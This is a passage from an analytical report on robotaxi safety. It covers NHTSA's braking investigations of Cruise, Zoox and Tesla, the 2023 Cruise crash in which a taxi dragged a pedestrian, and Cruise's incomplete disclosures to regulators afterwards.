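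Cruise also pointed out that this had happened only once in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. The figure is limited reassurance because presumably almost none of those turns involved a speeding car in the wrong lane. It is mostly evidence that the situation was rare, not of how often the software would have coped with it. Cruise's response to the crash was more convincing. It stopped its fleet making unprotected left turns and shrank the area where the taxis drove until it had updated the software, which it believed would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

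NHTSA opened a wider inquiry into Cruise's hard braking, PE22014, in December 2022, after receiving reports of three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. A safety operator was at the wheel in all three, and two people were injured, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Braking is particularly bad when someone is closing in from behind, because it gives them less time to stop.

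Investigators examined 7,632 occasions on which the Cruise system had commanded hard braking. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary from its Office of Defects Investigation, the agency selected these events using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". The total is therefore not a count of mistakes, and some of the stops may have saved lives. NHTSA concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

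That is about one crash for every 760 hard stops. At that rate, the 900 extra stops in the invented example would cause about one crash, not nine. The rate for needless stops could be higher, because drivers behind can often see the reason for a justified stop and brake too. It would also vary with traffic and speed.

The inquiry ended in August 2024 with recall 24E067, which covered Cruise's whole US fleet of 1,194 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) listed three causes of the unexpected braking. The software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, lose sensor precision because that person was so near, or react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. Cruise had updated its perception, prediction and planning software, and NHTSA accepted data showing that hard braking had become less common. Updating the software is a better remedy than making the car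 slower to brake, at least if the software still caught real hazards.

Cruise disagreed that a recall was necessary. It told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, but the recall notice gave no rates, so outsiders could not check the comparison. Even a low rate would not show that a recall was unnecessary. That depends on how many people get hurt, and a car that seldom brakes needlessly can still be dangerous if it tends to do so when a cyclist is right behind it.

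### Needless braking since Cruise

Zoox's robotaxis had a similar fault. NHTSA began investigating their sudden braking after two motorcyclists were injured, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, reports that the braking had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of whom were injured. Zoox conceded in its recall that the software might have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". A motorcyclist approaching fast from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk could trigger the fault, for example, according to NHTSA's recall acknowledgement (2025). The recall covered 258 vehicles, which Zoox had already updated by November 2024.

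These cases and the four injury crashes at Cruise suggest that a needless stop can injure people as well as cause discomfort and damage cars. Making cars quicker to brake for pedestrians ahead may increase the risk to motorcyclists behind.

Ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking also brake for hazards that are not there. In 2024, NHTSA extended an investigation of Honda's emergency braking to later CR-V and Accord models after counting 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to the problem. In 2025, it moved a separate investigation of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports to a more detailed engineering stage after counting 475 reported incidents and three crashes. These counts came from complaints and company reports, so some of the braking may have been justified. They still show that Uber could not have avoided the problem by using a carmaker's production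 braking system.

The Tesla investigation that ended in June 2026 had more reassuring results. Drivers had reported "phantom braking" in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars while using driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) reports about 25,900 incidents and no crashes. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds, often on a sunny day with shadows on the road. Some of the data was consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

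NHTSA closed the case without a recall but noted that it had not ruled out a defect. The drop in complaints is encouraging, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake needlessly, and NHTSA found that they rose around recalls and news coverage. More important for self-driving cars, the Tesla drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody in a driverless taxi can do.

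### What would justify a weaker braking response?

A developer that wants its cars to brake later or more gently should have to estimate how this would affect both kinds of mistake, needless braking and failing to brake in time, and how badly people would get hurt as a result. The evidence it collects day to day will tend to favour weaker braking, because operators notice every needless stop, whereas a car may go a long time without meeting a pedestrian for whom a one-second delay would be fatal. A developer can fill part of this gap by replaying recorded near misses with the delay switched on, and by staging hazards on a track. Even then, a car that stops for a dummy in all 50 trials could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

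If a safety argument relies on a person or another system to act while the car holds back from braking, the developer has to show that this person or system can act in time. Uber relied on an operator, but during the one-second delay a car at 43 mph covered about 19 of the last 22 metres before impact. An alert at the start of the delay would have added little risk, because a chime cannot cause a rear-end crash, although too many false chimes would teach operators to ignore them. Remote assistance could not fill this role in a driverless car, because nobody advising from a distance could be expected to understand a scene and respond within a second.

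A developer should also limit emergency braking only where the reason for limiting it applies. To protect cars behind, it can hold back the brakes only when somebody is following closely, although Cruise's recall shows that software can misjudge that too. To guard against sensor errors, it can delay braking for an object that has just appeared but not for one that several sensors have tracked for seconds. Neither reason supports a general rule against braking to soften a crash. If the crash is unavoidable, braking will usually help, and if the software is wrong, braking does the same harm as any other needless stop.

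Finally, the developer needs to test all the limits together, at the speeds the car will drive. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so at the lower speed it can wait until an object is much closer, and easier to identify, before it brakes.

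Driving slowly may be the best option for a developer that can't yet trust its software to brake. At 25 mph, a car that recognised a hazard 22.3 metres ahead could stop in about 16 metres, even with Uber's original caps on braking and jerk. The software would not have treated that as an emergency, so it would not have started action suppression.

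## How did the Cruise car come to drag a pedestrian?

The Cruise taxi hit the pedestrian on the night of 2 October 2023 because it braked too late, and it dragged her because it set off again after stopping. It was already driving slowly, never going faster than 19.1 mph that night.

Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with its regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent worked from data and interviews that Cruise supplied, and the public version of its analysis has many redactions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman (2024) merged the timings in the two reports into one sequence. He advised readers to assume that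 both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

### The first collision

The taxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light at Market Street, and a Nissan was in the lane to its left. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic ahead of her. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her in front of the taxi.

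| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3 before | Lidar detects the pedestrian on the pavement | Slowing for the red light |
| 7.9 before | She steps into the far crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 before | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
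| 0.78 before | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 before | The system starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 after | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 after | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 after | The taxi sets off again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 after | A wheel-slip fault triggers another stop | Slowing |
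| 8.8 after | The taxi comes to rest | 0 |

For most of the 38 seconds before the impact, the software did what Uber's had failed to do. It correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian and tracked her across one crosswalk, while she waited at the corner, and into the next. It also correctly predicted that she would be out of the taxi's lane before the taxi got there. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, which makes it a functional insufficiency, as in Tempe.

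As the Nissan approached the woman, the predicted paths of the two became consistent with a collision. But the system compared each path only with the taxi's own planned route, to see whether the taxi needed to give way. It did not check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other, so it had no basis for predicting that either would change course. When the Nissan struck her, the system was still predicting that both would stay out of the taxi's lane.

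Within a second of that impact, the software could classify and track her only intermittently. The last correct classification came 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. The system kept no record that a person it had tracked for half a minute must still be nearby. The taxi finally braked because it detected "occupied space" directly ahead, an object the software could not identify. Braking slowed it by only 0.5 mph before contact.

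Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have stopped the taxi just short of her. She landed in its lane at that moment, so a system responding only to her landing would have had to react instantly, which no real system can do. The taxi's system took about half a second to react. A slightly faster response would have reduced the speed of impact, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

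The Nissan hit the woman in view of the taxi's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the taxi hit her. If Cruise had designed the system to brake whenever a car hits a person in the next lane, it would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking in time. Exponent's summary concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, but Exponent's own stopping calculation implies that it could have been avoided.

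Such a rule would not bring back many false positives, since cars seldom hit pedestrians in the next lane. The software would sometimes detect such a collision by mistake, but a developer could measure how often by replaying recorded drives.

### Why the taxi set off again

Cruise's cars had a separate collision detection subsystem that sensed an impact, estimated how serious it was and selected a response. The response depended on what the car had hit and on which side, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, but in others it would stop where it was.

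The subsystem used the object tracks from just before contact to estimate where the impact had occurred. By then the woman was so low and close that the taxi's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The subsystem therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, although she had been in front of the bumper. After a side impact, Cruise's rules called for the taxi to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

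The missing pedestrian label made no difference at this stage, because Cruise had programmed the subsystem to treat anything that was not a vehicle as a person. The rules still let the taxi drive on after hitting a person with the side of the car, because they classified that kind of collision as safe to move away from.

The dragging depended on a second error. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was meant to take it, but the map showed the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. With a correct map, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was, but only by luck, because the software would still have had the wrong location for the woman.

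The taxi began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. The left-side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Traction control intervened 3.8 seconds after impact because her body was resisting the taxi's motion. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel's rotation had diverged so far from the other wheels' that the system registered a fault in the taxi and stopped it.

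A check for faults in the car, unrelated to detecting people, cut the dragging short. Exponent described the result as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that Cruise's cars slow gradually at that fault level, and the taxi took three more seconds to stop. It had dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet and could have gone on for 100 feet or a full block.

Exponent named the false side-impact label as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Both were mistakes in the data the rules relied on. A more basic cause is that Cruise used a single estimate to determine whether a car that had just hit a presumed person could move, and that estimate came from sensors that could not see under the bumper.

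### The limits of the minimal risk condition

Cruise intended the pullover to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. This makes sense after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can get hit from behind, make others swerve or hold up an ambulance. Human drivers usually pull over after scraping another car's door for the same reasons.

The reasoning no longer holds when somebody may be under the car. In an invented example, a taxi has hit something that might be a person, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that the person is now underneath. If the taxi moves, it will almost certainly injure them badly. If it waits a minute for someone in remote assistance to look, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that another vehicle will run into it and hurt somebody just as badly. Moving at once is about 40 times as dangerous as waiting. The two risks would be closer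 on a fast, unlit highway, so the right rule depends partly on the operational design domain. But waiting lets the car avoid an irreversible injury and still pull over a minute later.

The usual definitions of a minimal risk condition do not mention a person the car has already hit. California's regulations at the time described it as a low-risk state that the car enters when the automated driving system fails or a human does not take over when asked, neither of which had happened here. Koopman notes that SAE International, the standards body that wrote the industry definition, says safety is outside the scope of the document containing it. When the taxi came to rest with a rear tyre on the woman's legs, it met the SAE definition's requirement of being stable and stopped.

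Cruise may have preferred that its cars pull over because San Francisco had been complaining that they blocked streets and got in the way of firefighters. This is conjecture. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) says only that the criticism was "possibly" the reason, and the redacted Exponent report gives no reason beyond the wish to reach a minimal risk condition.

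The dates are some evidence against the idea that criticism led Cruise to adopt the pullover rule. The recall covered driverless software going back to October 2021, shortly after Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco and well before the most heated arguments of 2023. If the early versions already had the rule, later criticism cannot have produced it, although that criticism may have discouraged Cruise from making its cars wait instead.

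### What remote assistance could do

Cruise's remote assistance staff worked in a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona. The taxi sent them a three-second video of the collision within seconds, but the car had already begun to pull over by the time the video reached their screens, according to Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*. Cruise later told the California DMV that the car had moved on its own and that the staff gave input only after it had stopped.

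How much the operators saw is uncertain. About a week later, a Cruise employee interviewed two of them. According to the notes, one said of the impact, "You could see and hear the bumps," and the other saw that the taxi "was already pulling over to the side". Koopman concludes that the team seems to have known about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't establish this, because the bumps could have been the first impact or the wheel going over the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after Cruise's layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

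This information was not widely shared at first. A bystander's call alerted the emergency services at 9:31 p.m., two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted them. At 9:37 first responders spoke to an operator through the taxi and asked that it stay where it was. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood behind the taxi. Yet at 9:49 Cruise's incident team rated the crash as minor, and did not raise the rating to the highest level until 11:31. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer working from the remote assistance centre's data finally told colleagues in writing that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath.

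Better communication that night would have brought the facts out sooner, but it would not have prevented the dragging. The taxi moved again 1.83 seconds after impact, before remote staff in Arizona could have understood the scene. Remote assistance can protect a person under the car only if the car has to wait for it. Koopman recommends a brief wait like this after any detected collision, even when there is public pressure to keep lanes clear.

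He also argues that Cruise removed its safety operators from the cars too early, and that an operator would have prevented the dragging. The Uber crash in Tempe gives some support for this. Even an inattentive operator will normally notice a collision, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact although she had been looking at her phone.

### Two comparisons with a human driver

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the woman, but that an alert and attentive one would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without finding out what.

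The first conclusion rests on reaction times. Studies suggest that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and Exponent allowed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but the Nissan hit the woman only 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. After she landed in the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds remained, and drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect.

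Adding the times in this way is a little too pessimistic, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. Based on Exponent's calculation for the taxi, a driver who began braking within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact could have stopped in time. That response time is just inside the fast end of the range. A quick driver who treated the impact in the next lane as an emergency might have avoided her, but most drivers would have been too slow, and some might not have seen the impact because of glare or the windscreen pillar. It still seems unlikely that a human driver would have avoided her.

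The comparison also starts late, at the moment of the Nissan's impact. It gives the human driver the taxi's speed and position at that moment and measures only how quickly that driver would react. Koopman considers the earlier 2.6 seconds when the woman was crossing in front of the taxi and it sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph. California law requires drivers to exercise due care and reduce speed when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the taxi had done so, it would have been further away, and probably slower, when the Nissan threw her into its lane.

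The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and cleared the taxi's lane with seconds to spare, and many people would have pulled away from the light the same way. But not all of them would meet the standard in the draft UN regulation, which refers to a competent and careful human driver. A careful driver might well have slowed down on seeing someone stranded in the middle of the road ahead.

The second comparison is much less disputable. A human driver who feels a wheel go over something remembers that there was a person in the road and stops. Not every driver behaves well after that, and the Nissan driver fled, but a hit-and-run driver is not a reasonable standard for a robotaxi.

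Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing the standard by which it judges the taxi. When the taxi accelerates towards the crosswalk, Exponent treats it as a machine whose confident prediction justifies its speed. When it fails to foresee the Nissan's collision or loses track of the woman, Exponent treats it as an immature system facing something unusual. When it brakes late, Exponent compares it with what a human could have done, despite having calculated that a machine could have stopped. Exponent returns to treating it as an immature system when it drives over a person its camera can see.

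This criticism of Exponent is somewhat harsh, since its job was to find technical causes and it did say plainly that the dragging fell short of what an attentive human would have done. The objection has more force against a developer's safety argument, which has to keep to one standard. If Cruise had chosen a careful human as its standard, it could have defended the late braking fairly well, since half a second is faster than a person would have managed, but it would have had to accept that its car failed badly after the impact. If it had chosen the superior sensors and fast reactions that the industry usually advertises, both the dragging and the 2.1 seconds in which the taxi did not respond to the Nissan's impact would have counted against it.

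### Was the hazard foreseeable?

During Cruise's first analysis, staff described the scenario as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called it an "edge case". If they meant the exact sequence, in which a car in the next lane hits a pedestrian and throws her over its roof into the taxi's path, it is hard to blame them for not writing it down in advance.

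A hazard analysis does not have to predict the exact sequence of events that leads to a hazard. The hazard here was that the car might move while someone it had hit was underneath it. A person could also end up there after falling off a bicycle, tripping at a kerb or lying in the road, and in each case the car should stay still. Koopman argues that even the narrower event, a car knocking a pedestrian into another lane, is "quite foreseeable".

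The U.S. Department of Transportation also included post-crash behaviour in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles. The policy described this as the process for how a vehicle should perform after a crash and how its automation could be restored. The department's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the 2017 guidance that introduced VSSAs, kept post-crash behaviour as one of 12 safety elements for developers to consider.

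Cruise had built collision sensing, a severity scale and a set of stopping manoeuvres, and its rule that any unidentified object counts as a person was cautious. But it had not dealt with the chance that the subsystem would get the person's position wrong. The sensors were known to have a blind area near the car because of where they were mounted. One former employee told Mathews that the taxis could not see objects too close to the ground, and that staff joked about one running over the mayor's cat. That is an anonymous recollection after the event, so it proves little about what Cruise's safety engineers knew. But a test with a dummy lying in front of the bumper would have been cheap, and it might well have exposed the fault.

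### The recall of 950 vehicles

Cruise stopped running its cars without safety operators across the United States on 26 October 2023, more than three weeks after the crash and two days after California suspended its permits. In November it recalled the collision detection subsystem in all 950 units of its driverless software. According to the recall filing, after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", the software could try to pull over when the car should stay stationary. NHTSA noted that this movement could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

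Cruise developed a software update and said that, with it, the taxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to the road.

The filing does not explain how the update works. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, it shows that engineers who knew exactly what had happened could fix that case. The recall concerned only the response after an impact. It did not cover the failure to predict a collision between two other road users or the loss of tracking afterwards, which had put the taxi on top of the woman.

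In the version it submitted on 2 November, Cruise called the crash a "singular incident" and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 taxis had driven 50,000 miles a year, a hypothetical but modest figure for a taxi, the fleet would have covered 47.5 million miles a year. At Cruise's estimated rate, that would mean between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

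The crash itself suggests that the higher rate is closer to the truth. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise had driven a little over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance is about 5 percent at a rate of one per 100 million miles, and about 39 percent at one per 10 million. One crash cannot settle which rate is right. Vogt also reportedly used the description "extremely rare", but rarity is a poor reason to leave a hazard alone, because a growing fleet will eventually encounter it.

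Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE23018, into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Cruise identified 2,759 relevant reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. NHTSA counted five collisions, three of them with injuries, and found that the car had taken action to avoid the collision in all five. These figures seem to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's statement that the October crash was the first pedestrian injury in Cruise's five million miles, though the two counts may cover different periods. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise no longer had any cars on public roads, so it never had to decide whether the update was good enough for driverless service.

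### What the industry now expects after a collision

The most specific document since the Cruise crash is a best practice on what a driverless vehicle should do immediately after a crash. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2025), an industry group that publishes through SAE International, issued it in March 2025. It divides a crash into five stages and concentrates on the one just after impact, recommending how the vehicle should choose its behaviour and how developers should evaluate that choice. It also works through scenarios in which the right behaviour depends on the circumstances. In December, the AVSC (2025) published an information report that classifies and defines the conditions in which a driverless vehicle can be stopped. This should make it harder to use "minimal risk condition" for both a car parked at the kerb and one stopped on top of a person.

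Both documents are voluntary, as is the federal guidance on post-crash behaviour. For now, a developer would have to defend its choice only in a safety case, in jurisdictions that require one.

A simple safety claim would have caught the Cruise fault: after contact with anything that may be a person, the car does not move until someone has established where that person is. To support it, a developer could test the car with dummies in front of, beside and beneath it, including where the lidar cannot see them, and feed the software wrong map data and wrong impact locations to check that the car stays put. The claim needs exceptions, because a car that has stopped on a railway crossing or caught fire may have to move. Leaving those decisions to a remote assistant who can see the scene is better than relying on a rule about which side of the car was hit.

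## What did Cruise tell regulators about the dragging, and what followed?

By 7 a.m. on 3 October 2023, the morning after the crash, more than 100 people at Cruise had heard that the taxi had dragged the woman. Cruise staff spoke to eight public bodies about the crash that day but never brought up the dragging themselves. The officials who found out that day noticed it in a video.

Most of the detail comes from the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise released.

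### Who knew, and when

Cruise's contractors began arriving within 15 minutes of the crash. The one who photographed the blood on the road said he had some understanding that the taxi had dragged the woman. As instructed, he took his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures in the usual Slack channel. He believed the instruction was meant to protect her privacy. The pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. on, but its records don't show who looked at the pictures.

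Meanwhile, managers were focused on the news coverage. Early stories blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had done the same. Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Cruise a 14-second clip that proved another driver had hit the woman first. Managers reasonably wanted the stories corrected, but that effort took over the response. One vice president wrote that the company was "under siege". At 12:53 a.m. Cruise posted a statement that did not mention the dragging, because the people who wrote it did not yet know the dragging had happened.

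The full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Cruise's system alerted staff only when all the car's data had finished uploading, so nobody got an alert until 6:28. By then Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, had worked out from remote assistance data that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath, and had posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a channel with 77 members. Managers discussed it at a 6:00 meeting and senior leaders at 6:45. The two meetings had 109 named attendees, not counting people who joined from five conference rooms.

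### The briefings on 3 October

Six employees met at 9:05 a.m. to prepare for NHTSA. According to one attendee's notes, the deputy general counsel called the taxi's second movement the "biggest issue". The team chose to show the full recording so nobody could accuse Cruise of hiding anything. Wood would play the video, which would "speak for itself", and Cruise would wait for questions. The team also drafted an explanation of why the taxi had moved, to use if asked. Cruise used much the same approach all day.

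| Body | What happened on 3 October | When it received a copy of the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 10:05 a.m. video call with a faulty connection. According to Cruise, the mayor's adviser noticed the second movement but did not ask about dragging | No request recorded |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. video call. The picture failed before the taxi moved again | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
| California DMV, with the highway patrol | 11:30 a.m. meeting. The two sides disagree about what Cruise showed | 13 October |
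| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | 12:30 p.m. phone call. The two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | 3:30 p.m. video call. The full video played properly, several times | Seen in the meeting |

Quinn Emanuel's report gives the time of the mayor's office call as 9:05 in one place and 10:05 in another. The later time fits better because Wood was preparing for NHTSA at 9:05.

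In the NHTSA meeting, the video kept freezing or going blank because of Wood's home internet connection. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it at the impact to answer questions and never restarted it. An official asked whether remote staff could have detected a trapped pedestrian, and Wood said yes. Someone then remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a person underneath, though accounts differ on whether Wood or the official said it first. The remark was probably about keeping the car still for the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the taxi had already moved. A Cruise lawyer messaged a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the taxi moved and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it saw the rest.

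Replying to Cruise's email that morning, an NHTSA official had already asked for information on the car's control "following impact" and on whether the system could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. Cruise's senior director of federal affairs nevertheless later defended the briefing by saying that NHTSA could have asked.

Cruise's representative spoke by phone with Ashlyn Kong, an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). He told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered to play the video and that Kong had declined. Kong contradicted this in a sworn declaration filed by the commission (CPUC, 2023). She also swore he had told her that the taxi "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance" after the collision. Internal Cruise messages give some support to his account, but only about the offer. On 10 October, before the dispute arose, a colleague wrote that Cruise had offered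 the video but not shown it. If Kong is right about what he told her, Cruise gave the commission a false account of the crash almost nine hours after Wood's message.

The video worked at the city meeting, and an official soon asked whether it really showed the car moving with the woman under it. Cruise said yes, and questions followed. Two of the four Cruise employees present were also seeing the recording for the first time, and they noticed the movement at once.

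### Which video did the DMV see?

In its suspension order three weeks later, the DMV wrote that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recalled Wood playing the full video, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. The meeting agenda linked to a 12-second clip that Wood had cut at the request of the government affairs team. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that he played the clip, and Cruise's security staff searched his computer but could not determine whether he had. Wood said his media player's history listed only the full video.

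The DMV's description fits a full video that froze, and perhaps the 14-second clip, but not the 12-second clip, which ended before the taxi hit the woman. On 13 October a DMV official complained that a new video from Cruise was not the nine-camera one shown at the first meeting. The complaint does little to identify the earlier video, because the shorter clips also had nine camera views.

Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that the officials had probably not been able to see the end of it. The city meeting supports the second conclusion, because four city officials there saw the movement and asked about it, while none of the nine officials from the DMV and the highway patrol did. Some Cruise employees suggested that the DMV officials had looked away in shock, which may be true of one or two but is hard to believe of all nine.

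The firm called the argument over the video "beside the point" because no one disputed that Cruise had failed to tell the DMV about the dragging. According to Wood and a colleague, the closest anyone came was to mention that the car had entered a minimal risk condition. An expert might infer from this that the car had tried to pull over, but not that a woman was underneath it.

### What reporters saw

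Cruise gave journalists less than it gave regulators. It showed them a 21-second clip that ended just before the taxi hit the woman, and told them, on background, that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Staff wrote that statement before they knew it was wrong, but they kept giving it to reporters, and showing the clip, well into the afternoon of 3 October.

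This was deliberate, at least in part. At 6:45 that morning, senior leaders discussed correcting the public statement and decided against it. One attendee recalled a worry that editing it would damage the company's credibility. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press" and wanted to avoid another round of coverage. An employee summed up the leaders' position as not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

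Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Cruise had declined to add to its original statement. It dropped the "complete stop" sentence a week later, when one of its lawyers objected.

### The written reports to NHTSA

Under the Standing General Order, Cruise had to send NHTSA a report within a day of learning about the crash, another on the tenth day, and an update if it learned anything material. On the form, NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

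The paralegal who drafted the one-day report told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging. His superiors made small changes, such as replacing "launching the pedestrian" with "deflecting", but nobody suggested adding the taxi's second movement. The deputy general counsel, who a few hours earlier had called that movement the biggest issue, approved the text. Cruise filed it at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video.

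For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the woman's condition. A colleague who dealt with the police answered "unfortunately no", meaning there was no news of her condition. The paralegal thought this meant there was no news at all and, without a lawyer's review, filed a report saying there were no updates. Quinn Emanuel gives the filing date as 10 October, and NHTSA's *Consent Order* gives it as 11 October. By then Forbes had already reported the dragging, which the ten-day report left out.

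Cruise corrected the record on 3 November, disclosing that the taxi had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward". General Motors had pressed for the correction, and Cruise's chief legal officer agreed. One in-house lawyer thought it unnecessary because the recall filing would include the same information.

Some Cruise staff argued that the form was only meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened, and that the agency had the video anyway. The video does count in Cruise's favour, because it gave NHTSA the evidence on the first day, but the staff's reading of the form is weak, given its wording. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports for the consent order, it found four others that also needed more detail about the ADS or the incident. All four involved low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

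### How Cruise lost its permits

On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise in writing for the nine-camera video. Three days later Cruise instead showed the DMV a nine-minute recording from six cameras, without the low front views that captured the impact and the pullover most clearly. DMV officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the full video that day. NHTSA had received it ten days earlier.

By a meeting on 16 October, the officials were angry. One from the DMV said Cruise had misled them, and one from the highway patrol said Cruise had an "affirmative duty" to tell them things they had not asked about. Cruise's government affairs staff made calls that evening and thought they had repaired the relationship. On 23 October they learned, through a political consultant with a contact in the governor's office, that they had not.

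The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits at 10:28 the next morning, after Vogt, the chief executive, called the department's director to plead for more time. Cruise could still test with safety operators. The DMV said in its order that the taxi's behaviour suggested Cruise's cars could not respond safely to incidents involving a pedestrian, and that Cruise's silence about the pullover had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

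Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound", meaning Cruise's handling of its regulators, but the DMV's order also concerned the crash itself. Even if Cruise had been completely candid, it would have had to explain why its taxi drove off with a person underneath, and the DMV might have suspended the permits for that alone. Before it would consider reinstating them, the DMV wanted an analysis of the crash, proof that Cruise had tested its changes, and an explanation for the incomplete video.

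Twenty-one minutes after the order, Vogt published a blog post saying that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, including the full video. The CPUC had received the video only five days earlier, in response to a formal request. The post became part of the commission's case against the company.

### Did Cruise intend to mislead its regulators?

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. It concluded that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistaken judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Its assignment did not cover the safety of the cars.

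The case for this conclusion is fairly good. A company determined to hide the dragging from the DMV is unlikely to have sent the recording to NHTSA two hours later, or played it repeatedly to city officials that afternoon. Cruise was also too disorganised to coordinate much of a conspiracy. Its chief legal officer said he was at the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging, and different people attended each briefing without telling each other what had been said.

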